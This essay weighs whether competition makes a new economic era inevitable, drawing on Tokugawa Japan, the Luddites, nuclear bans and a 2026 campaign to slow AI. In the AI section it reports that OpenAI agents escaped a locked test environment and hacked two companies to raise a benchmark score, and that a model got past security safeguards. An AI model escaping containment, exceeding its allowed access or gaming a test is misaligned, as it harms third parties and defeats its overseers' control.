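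Countries might instead jointly build "treaty bots", robots designed to enforce an agreement on their makers. The countries would have to be sure that no one had sabotaged the design. A 2015 programming contest showed how difficult this could be. Competitors wrote software that was supposed to check whether an object was a nuclear weapon, so that inspectors could confirm a country was dismantling real ones. The software had to look legitimate to expert judges while secretly approving fakes. The winning program approved an object that held very little fissile material. A programming language that allows mathematical proofs about programs might have prevented that trick, but people could still misunderstand what they had proved.

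Some writers expect advanced AI systems to bargain far better than humans, because they could show each other their code and alter themselves so that they had to keep their promises. Assadi doubts this. If future systems resemble today's neural networks, their code may be about as hard for them to read as human brains are for us. Technology may also improve deception as quickly as it improves transparency. AI systems might also enforce agreements that humans have made, but that matters more for how long a block lasts.

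Agreement would also be easier if people had less to gain from fighting. An extra thousand dollars matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, so rich countries have less reason to risk a conflict. But the prize here is large enough to weaken this argument. If each doubling of wealth adds the same amount to a person's welfare, a 4,000-fold gain adds about twelve times as much as a single doubling. Someone who wouldn't risk much to double a fortune might risk a great deal to multiply it by 4,000.

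People's moral views might also converge, either because they learn more facts or because some moral views are correct and people eventually discover them. Assadi told Hear This Idea that he doubts the second will happen. Convergence would help only if people came to want the same outcome for everyone. If each country wanted a block but wanted even more to be the one that broke it, that shared preference would lead them to compete.

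### How reliable every state would have to be

Suppose 100 states agree to a block, and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of complying. The chance that all of them comply is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

So an agreement that nearly everyone is almost certain to keep would probably still have a violator.

| Number of states | Chance that each complies | Chance that all comply |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 90% |
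| 100 | 95% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 200 | 99% | 13% |

The difficulty of stopping every competitor depends on how many states are able to start the next era. If only ten of a hundred have the necessary factories and scientists, the other ninety can break their promises without much effect, at least until the technology gets cheaper. But firms or private groups might also be able to start it, and then there would be many more potential competitors than states.

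A violation also needn't end the block if others discover and stop it in time. If they stop nine violations in ten, each state has a 0.1 per cent chance of breaking the block, and the block's chance of holding rises from 37 to about 90 per cent. Enforcement can therefore matter as much as honesty. Enforcement would be hardest in an era of rapid growth, since the violator might soon be too strong to stop.

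The calculation also depends heavily on the assumption that the states decide independently. If they all followed a single consensus that had a 99 per cent chance of favouring the block, there would be a 99 per cent chance that they all complied and a 1 per cent chance that they all broke it.

### Whether a global elite already coordinates policy

Hanson believes something like this consensus exists. In *The World Forager Elite* (2020), he asks why, if strict regulation held back nuclear power in the United States, many other countries also regulated it strictly instead of trying to take the lead. He sees the same pattern elsewhere. Most countries copied the American decision to nationalise the radio spectrum, and China didn't defy the consensus against human cloning, though some observers expected it to. Early in 2020, public health authorities planned to treat the new coronavirus much as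 they had treated earlier ones. Then, according to Hanson, elites around the world talked and changed their minds, and most countries soon adopted lockdowns and masks.

Hanson argues that gossip and fear of blame lead regulators in different countries to adopt similar policies. Prestigious people across countries talk to each other until they roughly agree, then press the authorities to follow. If something goes wrong, a regulator who departed from the consensus will get far more blame than one who did what everyone else was doing. Hanson compares this to a forager band, which had no formal rules but could enforce a shared decision because anyone who refused to follow it lost status. In *Abstract Views Are Coming*, he calls the arrangement a "close substitute" for a world government.

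If Hanson is right, elites might block the next era just by deciding that it was shameful, without a world state or a treaty. But similar policies don't prove that elites coordinated them. Hanson mentions that nuclear power is close to weapons technology, so major powers may have pressed other countries to restrict it. He also cites John Nye's suggestion that the few countries able to use a new technology set the first rules, and cautious regulators elsewhere later copy them. A reader of his post thinks aviation rules come mainly from accidents, after which grieving families and their lawyers demand action.

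The coordination is also incomplete. France built enough reactors to get most of its electricity from nuclear power, whatever elites elsewhere thought of it. An exception like this is consistent with Hanson's theory, because he claims only a strong tendency, but a single exception might be enough to break a block on a new era.

Assadi questions whether elites are becoming more united. He told Hear This Idea that medieval Europe's elite shared Latin, the church and the great universities, and that family ties linked Europe's royal houses before the First World War. The German emperor and the British king were both grandsons of Queen Victoria, and the Russian tsar had married her granddaughter. Their countries still went to war in 1914. Assadi suspects that elite unity rises and falls, although the rises may now reach further because the whole world is connected.

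He also points out that many countries banned alcohol in the early twentieth century, so similar rules in different countries are nothing new. Hanson replied that they hadn't banned it to help the world against their own interests. Assadi doubts that countries restrict nuclear power for that reason either. This part of their disagreement matters most for blocking, because a country that refused the next era would give up a large advantage for everyone's benefit. Each country could have adopted most of the policies Hanson cites because it thought they were good for itself, or because its officials wanted to avoid blame.

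Recent politics doesn't clearly support either. A reader of *Beware Competent World Govt* argues that the United Nations, the World Trade Organization, NATO and the European Union are getting weaker. An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggests that the surge of nationalism may fade because younger voters in the United States and Europe are less nationalistic than their elders.

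Even a united elite might not block the next era for long. Hanson observes that under this system policy varies much more over time than between places, because elites sometimes change their minds. If they came to admire the next era, the same pressure that had stopped every country from entering it could lead them all to do so.

### Strong defensive advantage

The third condition makes agreement unnecessary. A community can keep an uncompetitive way of life if it can protect itself whatever its neighbours do. Assadi offers the Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean as a possible example. Until ships improved, the sea kept farmers from reaching foragers on the most isolated islands, without any effort by the foragers.

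Future technology might provide a similar barrier. In an extreme case, each state could own a bomb able to destroy the world and threaten to use it if anyone invaded. Space might also favour defenders, who could see an attack coming from far away. But an attacker could send a small, very fast object from any direction, and it might do terrible damage to a planet. Assadi has no firm view on which side space favours. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will carry groups of galaxies too far apart to affect one another.

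Carl Shulman suggests that a community might plan for such a time by competing as hard as its rivals until it is safe, then turning to what it really values. It would need great patience, and its values would have to survive a long period of living like its competitors.

Safety from attack isn't always enough to end competition. If whoever reaches a star first keeps it forever, the groups most obsessed with expansion could end up with most of the stars without fighting anyone. Competition can also continue inside a well-defended community, because its defences don't stop members who adopt a new way of life from outcompeting neighbours who refuse it.

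A strong defensive advantage equally protects people who refuse the next era and people who adopt it. Foragers on a remote island could remain foragers, but they couldn't stop people on the mainland from farming. Such an advantage could therefore let several eras exist side by side, while making a worldwide block harder to enforce.

### A lower bound on the chance of an evolutionary future

Assadi combines the three conditions into a formula. Write W for a world government, M for strong multilateral coordination and D for a strong defensive advantage. Then

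P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no W) × P(no M, given no W) × P(no D, given no W or M).

He doesn't put numbers into it. As an illustration, suppose a world government has a 40 per cent chance of arising. If it doesn't, strong coordination has a 30 per cent chance, and if that fails too, a strong defensive advantage has a 20 per cent chance. The chance of an evolutionary future is then at least

0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 34%.

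It is a lower bound because people could meet one of the conditions and still fail to control competition. A world government, for instance, might be too incompetent to do so. To get the bound below 5 per cent, someone would have to give each condition about a 63 per cent chance of being met, given that the earlier ones had not been. Few people have good grounds to be that confident about all three.

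The bound assumes that an evolutionary future is certain if none of the conditions arises. Someone who thinks that competition might stay weak, or might happen to produce the future people wanted, could put the chance at 75 per cent, which would lower the 34 per cent to about 25 per cent. Assadi also leaves out worlds in which humanity goes extinct or uncontrolled AI takes over first. If those have a 10 per cent chance, the original 34 per cent falls to about 30 per cent.

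The same numbers give an upper limit on the chance of a block. A defensive advantage doesn't stop the next era from arising elsewhere, so a worldwide block would need a world government or strong coordination. In the illustration, the chance of at least one of these is 1 − 0.6 × 0.7, or 58 per cent. If those with the power to block the next era wanted to do so half the time, the chance that they would try is half of that, or 29 per cent.

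## Past and present attempts to stop a new order

No ruler or movement seems to have tried to stop farming or industry everywhere. But rulers, workers and voters have often tried to keep a technology or a foreign way of life out of their own country or trade. These cases show who resists, what the resisters expect to happen and what defeats them. The 2026 campaign to slow AI belongs with these cases, although nobody knows yet how it will end.

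### Tokugawa Japan

Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them by the thousand. In 1600 the Tokugawa family won control of the country, and they ruled it as shoguns, or military governors, until 1868. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, use what followed as an example of competition overriding what people want. They say Japan largely got rid of firearms, and a social order dominated by samurai, the hereditary warriors, lasted for over 200 years. After 1853, the threat of Western colonisation forced Japan to take up guns again, along with Western customs that its elite had not wanted.

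The popular version of this story comes from Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). Perrin, a professor of English, argued that samurai disliked a weapon that let a peasant kill a trained swordsman. He wrote that the shogunate began licensing gunsmiths in 1607 and then ordered few guns. He had nuclear weapons in mind and wanted to show that a country could give up a weapon it had mastered.

Historians of Japan have doubts about Perrin's account. David Howell, in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), describes a countryside where guns remained common because villagers used them to drive boar and deer away from their crops. Lords kept arsenals and samurai went on practising gunnery. There were hardly any battles after 1638, so armies had little use for new guns, which explains much of what Perrin attributed to samurai values. The shogunate controlled who could own guns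 and for what purpose, but Japan did not give them up.

The limits on foreign contact are better documented. Between 1633 and 1639 the shogunate forbade Japanese people to travel abroad and expelled the Portuguese. Dutch and Chinese merchants could still trade at Nagasaki, and Japan kept up relations with Korea and the Ryukyu kingdom. The shoguns did object to foreign values, since they regarded Christianity as a corrupting creed. They also feared that converts would be loyal to foreign powers, and that lords in the south-west would use trade to buy weapons. A revolt at Shimabara in 1637, in which many of the rebels were Christians, made these fears much worse.

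None of them could have foreseen industry, which didn't exist anywhere yet. They wanted to prevent invasion and civil war, and accidentally delayed the industrial era in the process.

Japan's Tokugawa rulers found it fairly easy to coordinate. The shogun was stronger than any other lord, and he kept the lords' families in his capital as hostages. The sea made it hard for outsiders to interfere. The limits on foreign contact held for 214 years, from 1639 to 1853, although Japan changed a good deal in that time. Cities and trade grew, and some merchants became much richer than the samurai who officially ranked above them.

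After Britain defeated China in the First Opium War, the shogunate saw that Japan's isolation was under threat and withdrew an order to fire on foreign ships on sight. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with four warships and demanded that Japan open its ports, and the shogunate signed a treaty the next year. Rebels overthrew the shogunate in 1868, and the new government set out to industrialise. Japan's rulers could keep the country isolated only as long as no stronger naval power cared enough to stop them.

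### Railways and factories under the Habsburgs and the tsars

By the early nineteenth century, rulers in central and eastern Europe could see industry at work in Britain. Francis I, who ruled the Habsburg lands until 1835, opposed industrialization there. Acemoglu and Robinson recount in *Why Nations Fail* (2012) that he banned new factories in Vienna from 1802 to 1811 and rejected a plan for a railway because he feared it would bring revolution. He had some reason to fear this, since French revolutionaries had executed his aunt, Marie Antoinette.

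Russia's finance minister, Egor Kankrin, thought railways were a luxury that encouraged people to travel for no good reason. In 1849, a year after revolutions broke out across Europe, the Russian government restricted new factories in Moscow because it feared having so many workers in one place.

These rulers had much better foresight than the shoguns. They expected industry to create crowds of workers who would be hard to govern, and in Russia that is roughly what happened. Their behaviour fits the theory of political losers, in which rulers block a technology if they expect to lose power because of it. But the case can't show whether they were protecting their power or their values, because an emperor who believed that God had appointed him would have seen the loss of his throne as a moral disaster too.

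Each ruler could decide by decree whether to allow railways in his own empire, but his decrees did not bind his neighbours. Russia, Austria and Prussia had formed the Holy Alliance in 1815 and cooperated against revolution for decades, so they already had a body for agreeing on a common policy. They never used it against railways, and Prussia built a large network.

Resistance to railways was also short. Austria's first steam railway opened in 1837, only seven years after the line from Liverpool to Manchester, and Russia opened a short line that year. A railway joined Moscow and St Petersburg in 1851. War ended most of the remaining resistance. Russia lost the Crimean War in 1856 with no railway south of Moscow to supply its troops. A new tsar then promoted railways and freed the serfs. In 1866 Prussia used five railway lines to bring up its army against Austria, which had only one line to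 the front, and won in seven weeks.

The effect of these rulers' hostility is easy to overstate. The economic historian David Good finds in *The Economic Rise of the Habsburg Empire* (1984) that the Habsburg economy grew gradually over a long period. If he is right, Francis held it back less than the stories about him suggest. Poor soil, mountains and a lack of navigable rivers would have slowed industry even under an emperor who was more enthusiastic about it.

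### The Luddites

The Luddites had no power to begin with. Between 1811 and 1816, textile workers in the English Midlands and North broke machines in the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. Knitters in Nottinghamshire smashed frames that their employers used to make cheap, shoddy stockings. Croppers in Yorkshire, who finished woollen cloth by hand, attacked machines that did the same job. Weavers in Lancashire attacked power looms.

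They had tried the law first. The croppers asked Parliament to enforce an old statute against one of the machines, the gig mill, but Parliament repealed the statute in 1809. A bill to protect the knitters passed the House of Commons in 1812, but the Lords rejected it.

The Luddites foresaw quite well what machines would do to their own trades, partly because it was already happening. They complained about wages, bad workmanship and broken customs, and did not need to picture industrial society as a whole. The historian Eric Hobsbawm, in *The Machine Breakers* (1952), called their actions "collective bargaining by riot". Many of them did not object to machines themselves. Knitters had worked on frames for two centuries, and they often spared the frames of employers who paid the usual rates.

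Small groups bound by secret oaths could raid a mill at night, but they couldn't cover a whole industry, let alone other countries. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers and made frame-breaking punishable by death, and in January 1813 it hanged 17 men at York. Some Nottinghamshire employers raised their rates for a time. But in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), E. P. Thompson cites figures showing that Yorkshire had 5 gig mills in 1806 and 72 in 1817. The croppers may have slowed some employers down for a few years.

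The Luddites lost to their own government, which was at war with Napoleon for most of the period and did not want its export trades disrupted. Foreign competition played little part in their defeat.

### Nuclear power since the 1970s

Hanson thinks ordinary voters had more success against nuclear power. He writes on Overcoming Bias that fifty years ago the public had an unusually vivid picture of a nuclear future and "basically voted no".

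Public votes on nuclear power had mixed results. In June 1976, Californians voted about two to one against a measure that would have severely restricted nuclear plants, and voters in six other states rejected similar measures that November. In 1978, 50.5 per cent of Austrian voters opposed opening a finished plant at Zwentendorf, and it never opened. Some may have voted no to get rid of the chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, who had hinted that he would resign if he lost. Swedes voted in 1980 to phase out nuclear power, and Italians voted against it in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster.

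US electricity companies cancelled more than a hundred reactors. They cancelled many of them before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, because demand was growing more slowly than they had expected and building costs were rising fast. Hanson could answer that fear led to stricter safety rules, which pushed up the costs. That is partly true, so it is hard to say how much of the outcome the public chose.

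Most opponents of nuclear power talked about accidents, radioactive waste and nuclear weapons. Some objected more broadly that reactors would require a centralised and heavily policed society, which comes closer to rejecting a future because of its values. If Morris is right that values follow energy, a great jump in cheap energy might have led to a new era. But reactors were mainly another way to make the electricity people already got from coal, gas and dams.

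This helps explain why some of the bans have lasted so long. Austria has lost very little by keeping its ban for 48 years, since it can buy electricity from its neighbours, some of which have reactors. Sweden kept to its decision less firmly, and in 2010 its parliament allowed new reactors to replace old ones. Worldwide, nuclear power's share of electricity has fallen from about 17 per cent in the mid-1990s to about 9 per cent, while China has been building reactors faster than any other country. The public in some countries slowed nuclear power but never had a way to stop it everywhere.

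### Human cloning and heritable gene editing

The limits on cloning people are closer to a worldwide block. In 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Many countries banned human cloning within a few years, and in 2005 the United Nations passed a nonbinding declaration against it. Thirty-four countries voted against the declaration, largely because it seemed to rule out cloning embryos for medical research. Nearly thirty years after Dolly, nobody has shown convincingly that a cloned human baby has been born.

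Governments have been almost as strict about heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that later generations could inherit. In *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, Baylis, Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn (2020) found that, of 96 countries with relevant policies, 75 prohibited using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy and none explicitly permitted it.

In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that, despite the ban, he had edited the genes of twin girls in the hope of protecting them from HIV. A third edited baby was born in 2019. Scientists around the world condemned him, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China then made the practice a crime. Nobody is known to have repeated the experiment since. The ban lasted despite this breach because the three edited children gave China no advantage that other countries had to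 match.

People object to these technologies partly for safety reasons. When Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, they put 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers to get two healthy babies. But many people also worry about human dignity, parents designing their children, and a society divided by genes. Of all the older cases, this one comes closest to people foreseeing a future and rejecting it because of its values.

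The ban has also denied people little so far. Cloning offers infertile couples little that other fertility treatments don't. Critics raised some of the same objections to in vitro fertilisation before the first birth in 1978, and most of the opposition faded once the procedure gave infertile couples children. The ban hasn't yet been tested against editing that could safely make children much healthier or more intelligent. American start-ups began raising money for research toward such editing in 2025.

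### The campaign to slow AI in 2026

Advanced AI is the technology now most likely to start a successor era. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement in which they asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI down if that ever became necessary. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among those who signed. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that they did not ask anyone to change the pace immediately.

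An accident a few weeks earlier had made the subject urgent. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), AI agents at OpenAI escaped a locked testing environment and reached the open internet. They then hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its training.

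The fullest argument for slowing down came on 12 September from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns that progress could become too fast for anyone to control because AI systems have begun helping to build their successors. He also worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

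Amodei proposes three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He says explicitly that training should continue. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have been pointless, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from models that weak. He argues that even an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

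The signers and executives have described what they expect to happen in much more detail than the shoguns or the Luddites did, but they mainly fear losing control. They mostly don't say that a later society would have the wrong ideas about family, rank or religion. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came closer to saying this in an essay of 30 November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, quotes them as wanting to preserve "individual agency, freedom, and humanity's control over its own future". This is a demand about who decides, and it would apply even to AIs whose values people liked.

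Lotz cites Axios's reporting that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand over authority to superintelligent systems safely, without fighting to keep control. Amodei has disputed the reporting and rejects the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI.

### What the companies did and what Washington refused

OpenAI stopped training its most powerful models again in September, after one of them got round security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Anthropic delayed training its next model without an incident to prompt it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had put off pretraining the model from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities.

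The delay set Anthropic back. Amodei writes that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would use up about an eighth to a quarter of such a lead over China if Chinese companies kept working at their usual speed. But UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, which will win back part of the lost time. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, and said it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

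Donald Trump, the US president, opposed any general slowdown. Speaking in Ireland the day after Amodei's first essay, he said that "whoever wins AI, wins", as reported in WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He meant mainly that the United States must stay ahead of China. The Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, also rejected a moratorium because he expected China to overtake the United States.

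Trump's second argument is about motives. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that he called the warnings "a hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. His former AI adviser, David Sacks, accused Amodei of wanting rules that would protect Anthropic from newer rivals. Sacks also told the companies to slow down on their own if they were frightened, and said they had a selfish reason to do so, because a serious cyberattack could expose them to huge legal claims.

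Sacks is right that a company needs nobody's permission to stop, but his advice doesn't address the companies' worry about competition. If Anthropic stops and OpenAI doesn't, Anthropic loses customers and OpenAI still builds the next model. Amodei notes that some useful coordination between companies is legally difficult without government help, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals can agree to.

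On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and does not limit how fast companies may train new models, so it is consistent with Trump's refusal to slow down.

China has not offered to slow down either. NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'* reports that its foreign ministry criticised "fearmongering" about AI and called for open and inclusive development. The two governments have at least agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A hotline could help them contain an accident, but neither government could use it to find out whether the other was secretly training a stronger model.

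### Which measures would delay AI and which would prevent it

Almost everything in this campaign aims to make AI safer or delay it. Among people with the power to block AI, far fewer support blocking it than support these aims.

| Measure | Who is behind it | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | AI company employees | Prepare to delay |
| Pauses and delays in training | OpenAI, Anthropic | Make safe, with a short delay |
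| White House accord | US president and six companies | Make safe |
| Five principles for a US law | Amodei | Make safe and delay |
| Moving cap on superintelligence | OpenAI | Delay, perhaps for good |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders and Casar | Prevent |

Amodei writes in his second essay that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposes a US law based on risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a pacing requirement, and a speed limit on using new models to build better ones. Anthropic has adopted a version of the speed limit and will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable models. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he suggests the law could require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

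How much this would slow progress depends on how often new models appear. Suppose a company trains one every three months and can't do any useful work on the next while it waits. A 14-day wait would then lengthen the cycle by about 15 per cent, and a 90-day wait would roughly double it. In practice researchers could keep using the older model, so the real delay would be smaller. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, thinks nothing in the plan would prevent progress from becoming dramatically faster.

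OpenAI's proposal is harder to classify. OpenAI wants to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and to raise the limit as safety techniques improve. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, quotes the company as saying that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it at the cost of human control over the future. If the techniques improve steadily, the limit only delays superintelligence. If they never become good enough, and everyone obeys the limit, it blocks superintelligence permanently. Hanson suspected much the same of the pause that people were demanding in 2023.

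The clearest attempt at prevention is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI until the United States had comprehensive rules. Congress had not passed it by early December. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that Democrats take control of both houses in January and that their leaders want some kind of AI law. That does not mean they support this bill, and Trump could veto it or any other AI law.

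Even if the bill passed, it would bind only people subject to American law. Unless other countries with advanced AI agreed to do the same, it would not stop the rest of the world, just as Francis's refusal of a railway did not.

Amodei's phrase about stopping AI combines two separate claims. "Infeasible" is about whether competitors could coordinate, and "undesirable" is about whether people should want to stop. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz presses him to say whether an indefinite pause would be good if every relevant party joined. Amodei's other reasons, that AI will bring great benefits and that companies can build it safely, suggest that he would still say no. A rival who would say yes might behave exactly as Amodei does for as long as no agreement was available.

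Mowshowitz also reports that embedded evaluators, the most promising part of the plan, have started work, but that companies are giving them less access than a full employee has, partly to protect trade secrets. A country that wanted to check how close a rival was to creating ems would run into the same difficulty, which has arisen here even though the companies invited the evaluators in.

There is also reason to doubt that Anthropic privately wants the strong law its chief executive describes, whereas the Habsburg emperors did want what they ordered. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, an AI law organisation, says that Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. He wants to see whether the company will support a law as strong as the one its chief executive describes.

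### Why some attempts lasted and others did not

| Case | Main objection | How long it held | What ended or weakened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokugawa limits on foreign contact | Christianity and threats to the shogun's power | 214 years | Western warships |
| Habsburg and Russian resistance | Fear of revolution | From a few years to a few decades | New rulers and lost wars |
| Luddites | Lost work and broken customs | A few years at most | Their own government |
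| Nuclear power bans | Accidents, waste and weapons | 30 years in Sweden, 48 so far in Austria | Changes of policy |
| Cloning and heritable editing limits | Safety and human dignity | Nearly 30 years so far | One known breach, of the limits on editing |

Japan and Russia both held out until a stronger rival made the danger of refusing obvious. Attempts can also fail from within. Francis's policy ended when he died, and the Luddites lost to people in their own country who wanted the new machines. Outside rivals matter most when the people inside a country are united, as Japan's rulers more or less were.

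The bans that have spread across many countries cover narrow technologies. Austria can do without nuclear power because it has other sources of electricity, and a country that forbids cloning gives its rivals almost no advantage. Neither ban shows that countries would give up a technology like the steam engine, which made them richer and better armed in dozens of ways.

Advanced AI has more in common with the steam engine. It is useful in war, science and most kinds of office work, and the leaders of both main rivals say they want to develop it. It may be easier to control in one respect, because only a few companies in a few countries can now train the strongest models, whereas the shogun had to watch some 260 lords. But people can copy a finished model in minutes, which they could not do with a railway.

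No case in the table meets all the conditions of the original claim, which requires people to foresee a whole new era, judge it by their own values and successfully act together against it everywhere. The opponents of cloning had foresight and a good deal of agreement, but cloning was a much smaller change than a new era. The campaigners of 2026 may foresee a whole new era, but most of them want it to come, only later and more safely.

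### Why successful blocks are hard to find

These cases don't show that blocks of broad technologies always fail, because a completely successful block might leave no evidence. If foragers in some valley had driven out the first family to plant a field, archaeologists would find the foragers' camps and assume that nobody there had thought of farming. Failed blocks are easier to find because they leave records of hanged rioters and broken treaties, and because people want to write the history of the technologies that spread.

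Suppose that a share s of all attempts succeed completely, and that historians notice a share a of the successes and a share b of the failures. Then

share of successes among the cases historians know = sa / (sa + (1 − s)b).

If half of all attempts succeed, and historians notice 10 per cent of the successes and 90 per cent of the failures, only 10 per cent of the known cases will be successes. A reader who took the history books at face value would underestimate the success rate by a factor of five. Nobody knows what shares historians really notice, so this calculation can't correct the record, but it does show that a list of famous failures is weak evidence that most attempts fail.

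Even when a decision is well documented, it may be unclear what it prevented. Between 1405 and 1433 the Ming emperors of China sent huge fleets as far as East Africa, and then they stopped. Officials complained of the cost, and the government had nomads to fight in the north. If the voyages had continued, they might have led to colonies, world trade and perhaps an earlier industrial revolution, or they might have changed little. The officials who ended them weren't trying to block a new era, and historians can't say whether they did.

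The two great transitions, to farming and to industry, are also weak evidence about how likely blocking was to fail, because nobody could be living in the industrial era if either had been blocked for good. Farming is slightly better evidence, since people in several parts of the world took it up independently and a local refusal could not have stopped them all. Industry began in one place, so a determined British government in 1700 might have delayed it for a long time, and people living through the delay would not have known what industry could bring.

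Other biases can make restraint look more successful than it was. Writers who want to show that restraint is possible look for examples, and they repeat striking ones even when specialists doubt them, as happened with the story that Japan gave up guns. People also tend to credit a ban when a technology fails to spread, although the technology may have been expensive or hardly anyone may have wanted it. This could be true of human cloning.

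Researchers could avoid part of the problem by starting with places instead of famous attempts. They could list neighbouring societies that had access to the same new crop or machine at about the same time, then find out which refused it, why, and for how long. This would include little-known refusals that lasted. It would still miss any worldwide refusal, because there would be no adopters to compare with.

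## How long a block could last and how many eras would follow

Tokugawa Japan's limits on foreign contact held for 214 years, longer than any other attempt described above. A block that kept the next era away for good would have to last far longer. If a block had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year, it would last 1,000 years on average, but it would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years, roughly how long people have farmed. To have at least an even chance of lasting a million years, a block would need a yearly chance of failure no higher than about 1 in 1.4 million.

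No human institution is known to be that reliable. But several researchers think advanced AI could make such an institution possible, mainly by preventing whoever is in charge from changing their values.

### Changing values without a new era, and new eras without changing values

Values can drift within an era, as they did during the farming era. In *A Post-Em-Era Hint*, Hanson notes that the first known writing is about 5,000 years old, and that about 2,500 years ago writing became common enough to bring major religious changes around the world. Meanwhile, the economy kept doubling at the same slow rate. If some power had frozen technology in 500 BC, people could still have left their local gods for Christianity or Islam.

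Preventing all such drift would take more control than banning a technology. The forum post *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes Hanson's argument that many small choices tend to move together and can add up, within a few decades, to changes that are enormously costly to undo. He thinks stopping this for centuries would require far more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics.

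Values can also stay fixed while technology changes. A government might permanently value exploration or insist on deciding everything by vote, and still adopt every new invention. Its people could then pass through several eras under the same values. This would be difficult if a new way of life favored different values, as farming favored respect for rank.

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most detailed case that people could fix values for a very long time. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The three define global value lock-in as happening at a given time if powerful actors could have adopted many different values before then, but afterwards hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any others. A lock-in that eventually ends still counts if it lasts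 at least millions of years and makes a large difference to how good the future is. They argue that lock-in will become feasible, not that it will happen.

### Why earlier rulers could not make their values last

Many rulers have wanted their regimes to last forever. Caplan (Econlib, 2005), who asked whether a stable totalitarian world order could arise, found one comfort in how short-lived the main totalitarian regimes were. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao died.

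Finnveden and colleagues list four things that have brought down regimes or changed their values: foreign enemies, the ageing and death of leaders, new technology, and rebellion. Foreign enemies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. The printing press helped to spread Protestantism. The importance of leaders' ageing and death is less clear. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China, but an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

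A lasting institution would have to deal with all four. Finnveden and his colleagues think it could do so with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

### Storing values and correcting errors

Values have to survive in enough detail to settle questions that nobody has thought of yet. Millions of people still follow the Bible, but they can't ask its writers about a new technology. A future institution could instead store a whole mind, such as an emulation of a founder or an AGI that had questioned the founders at length about difficult cases. If officials disagreed about what a rule meant, they could run the mind and ask it.

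Hardware fails, so the institution would keep several copies of everything, compare them regularly and restore any that differed from the majority. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong between checks, independently of the others. The chance that most of the copies go wrong together falls quickly as their number grows:

| Copies | Chance that the majority is wrong |
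|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | about 1 in 3,400 |
| 5 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 7 | about 1 in 2.9 million |

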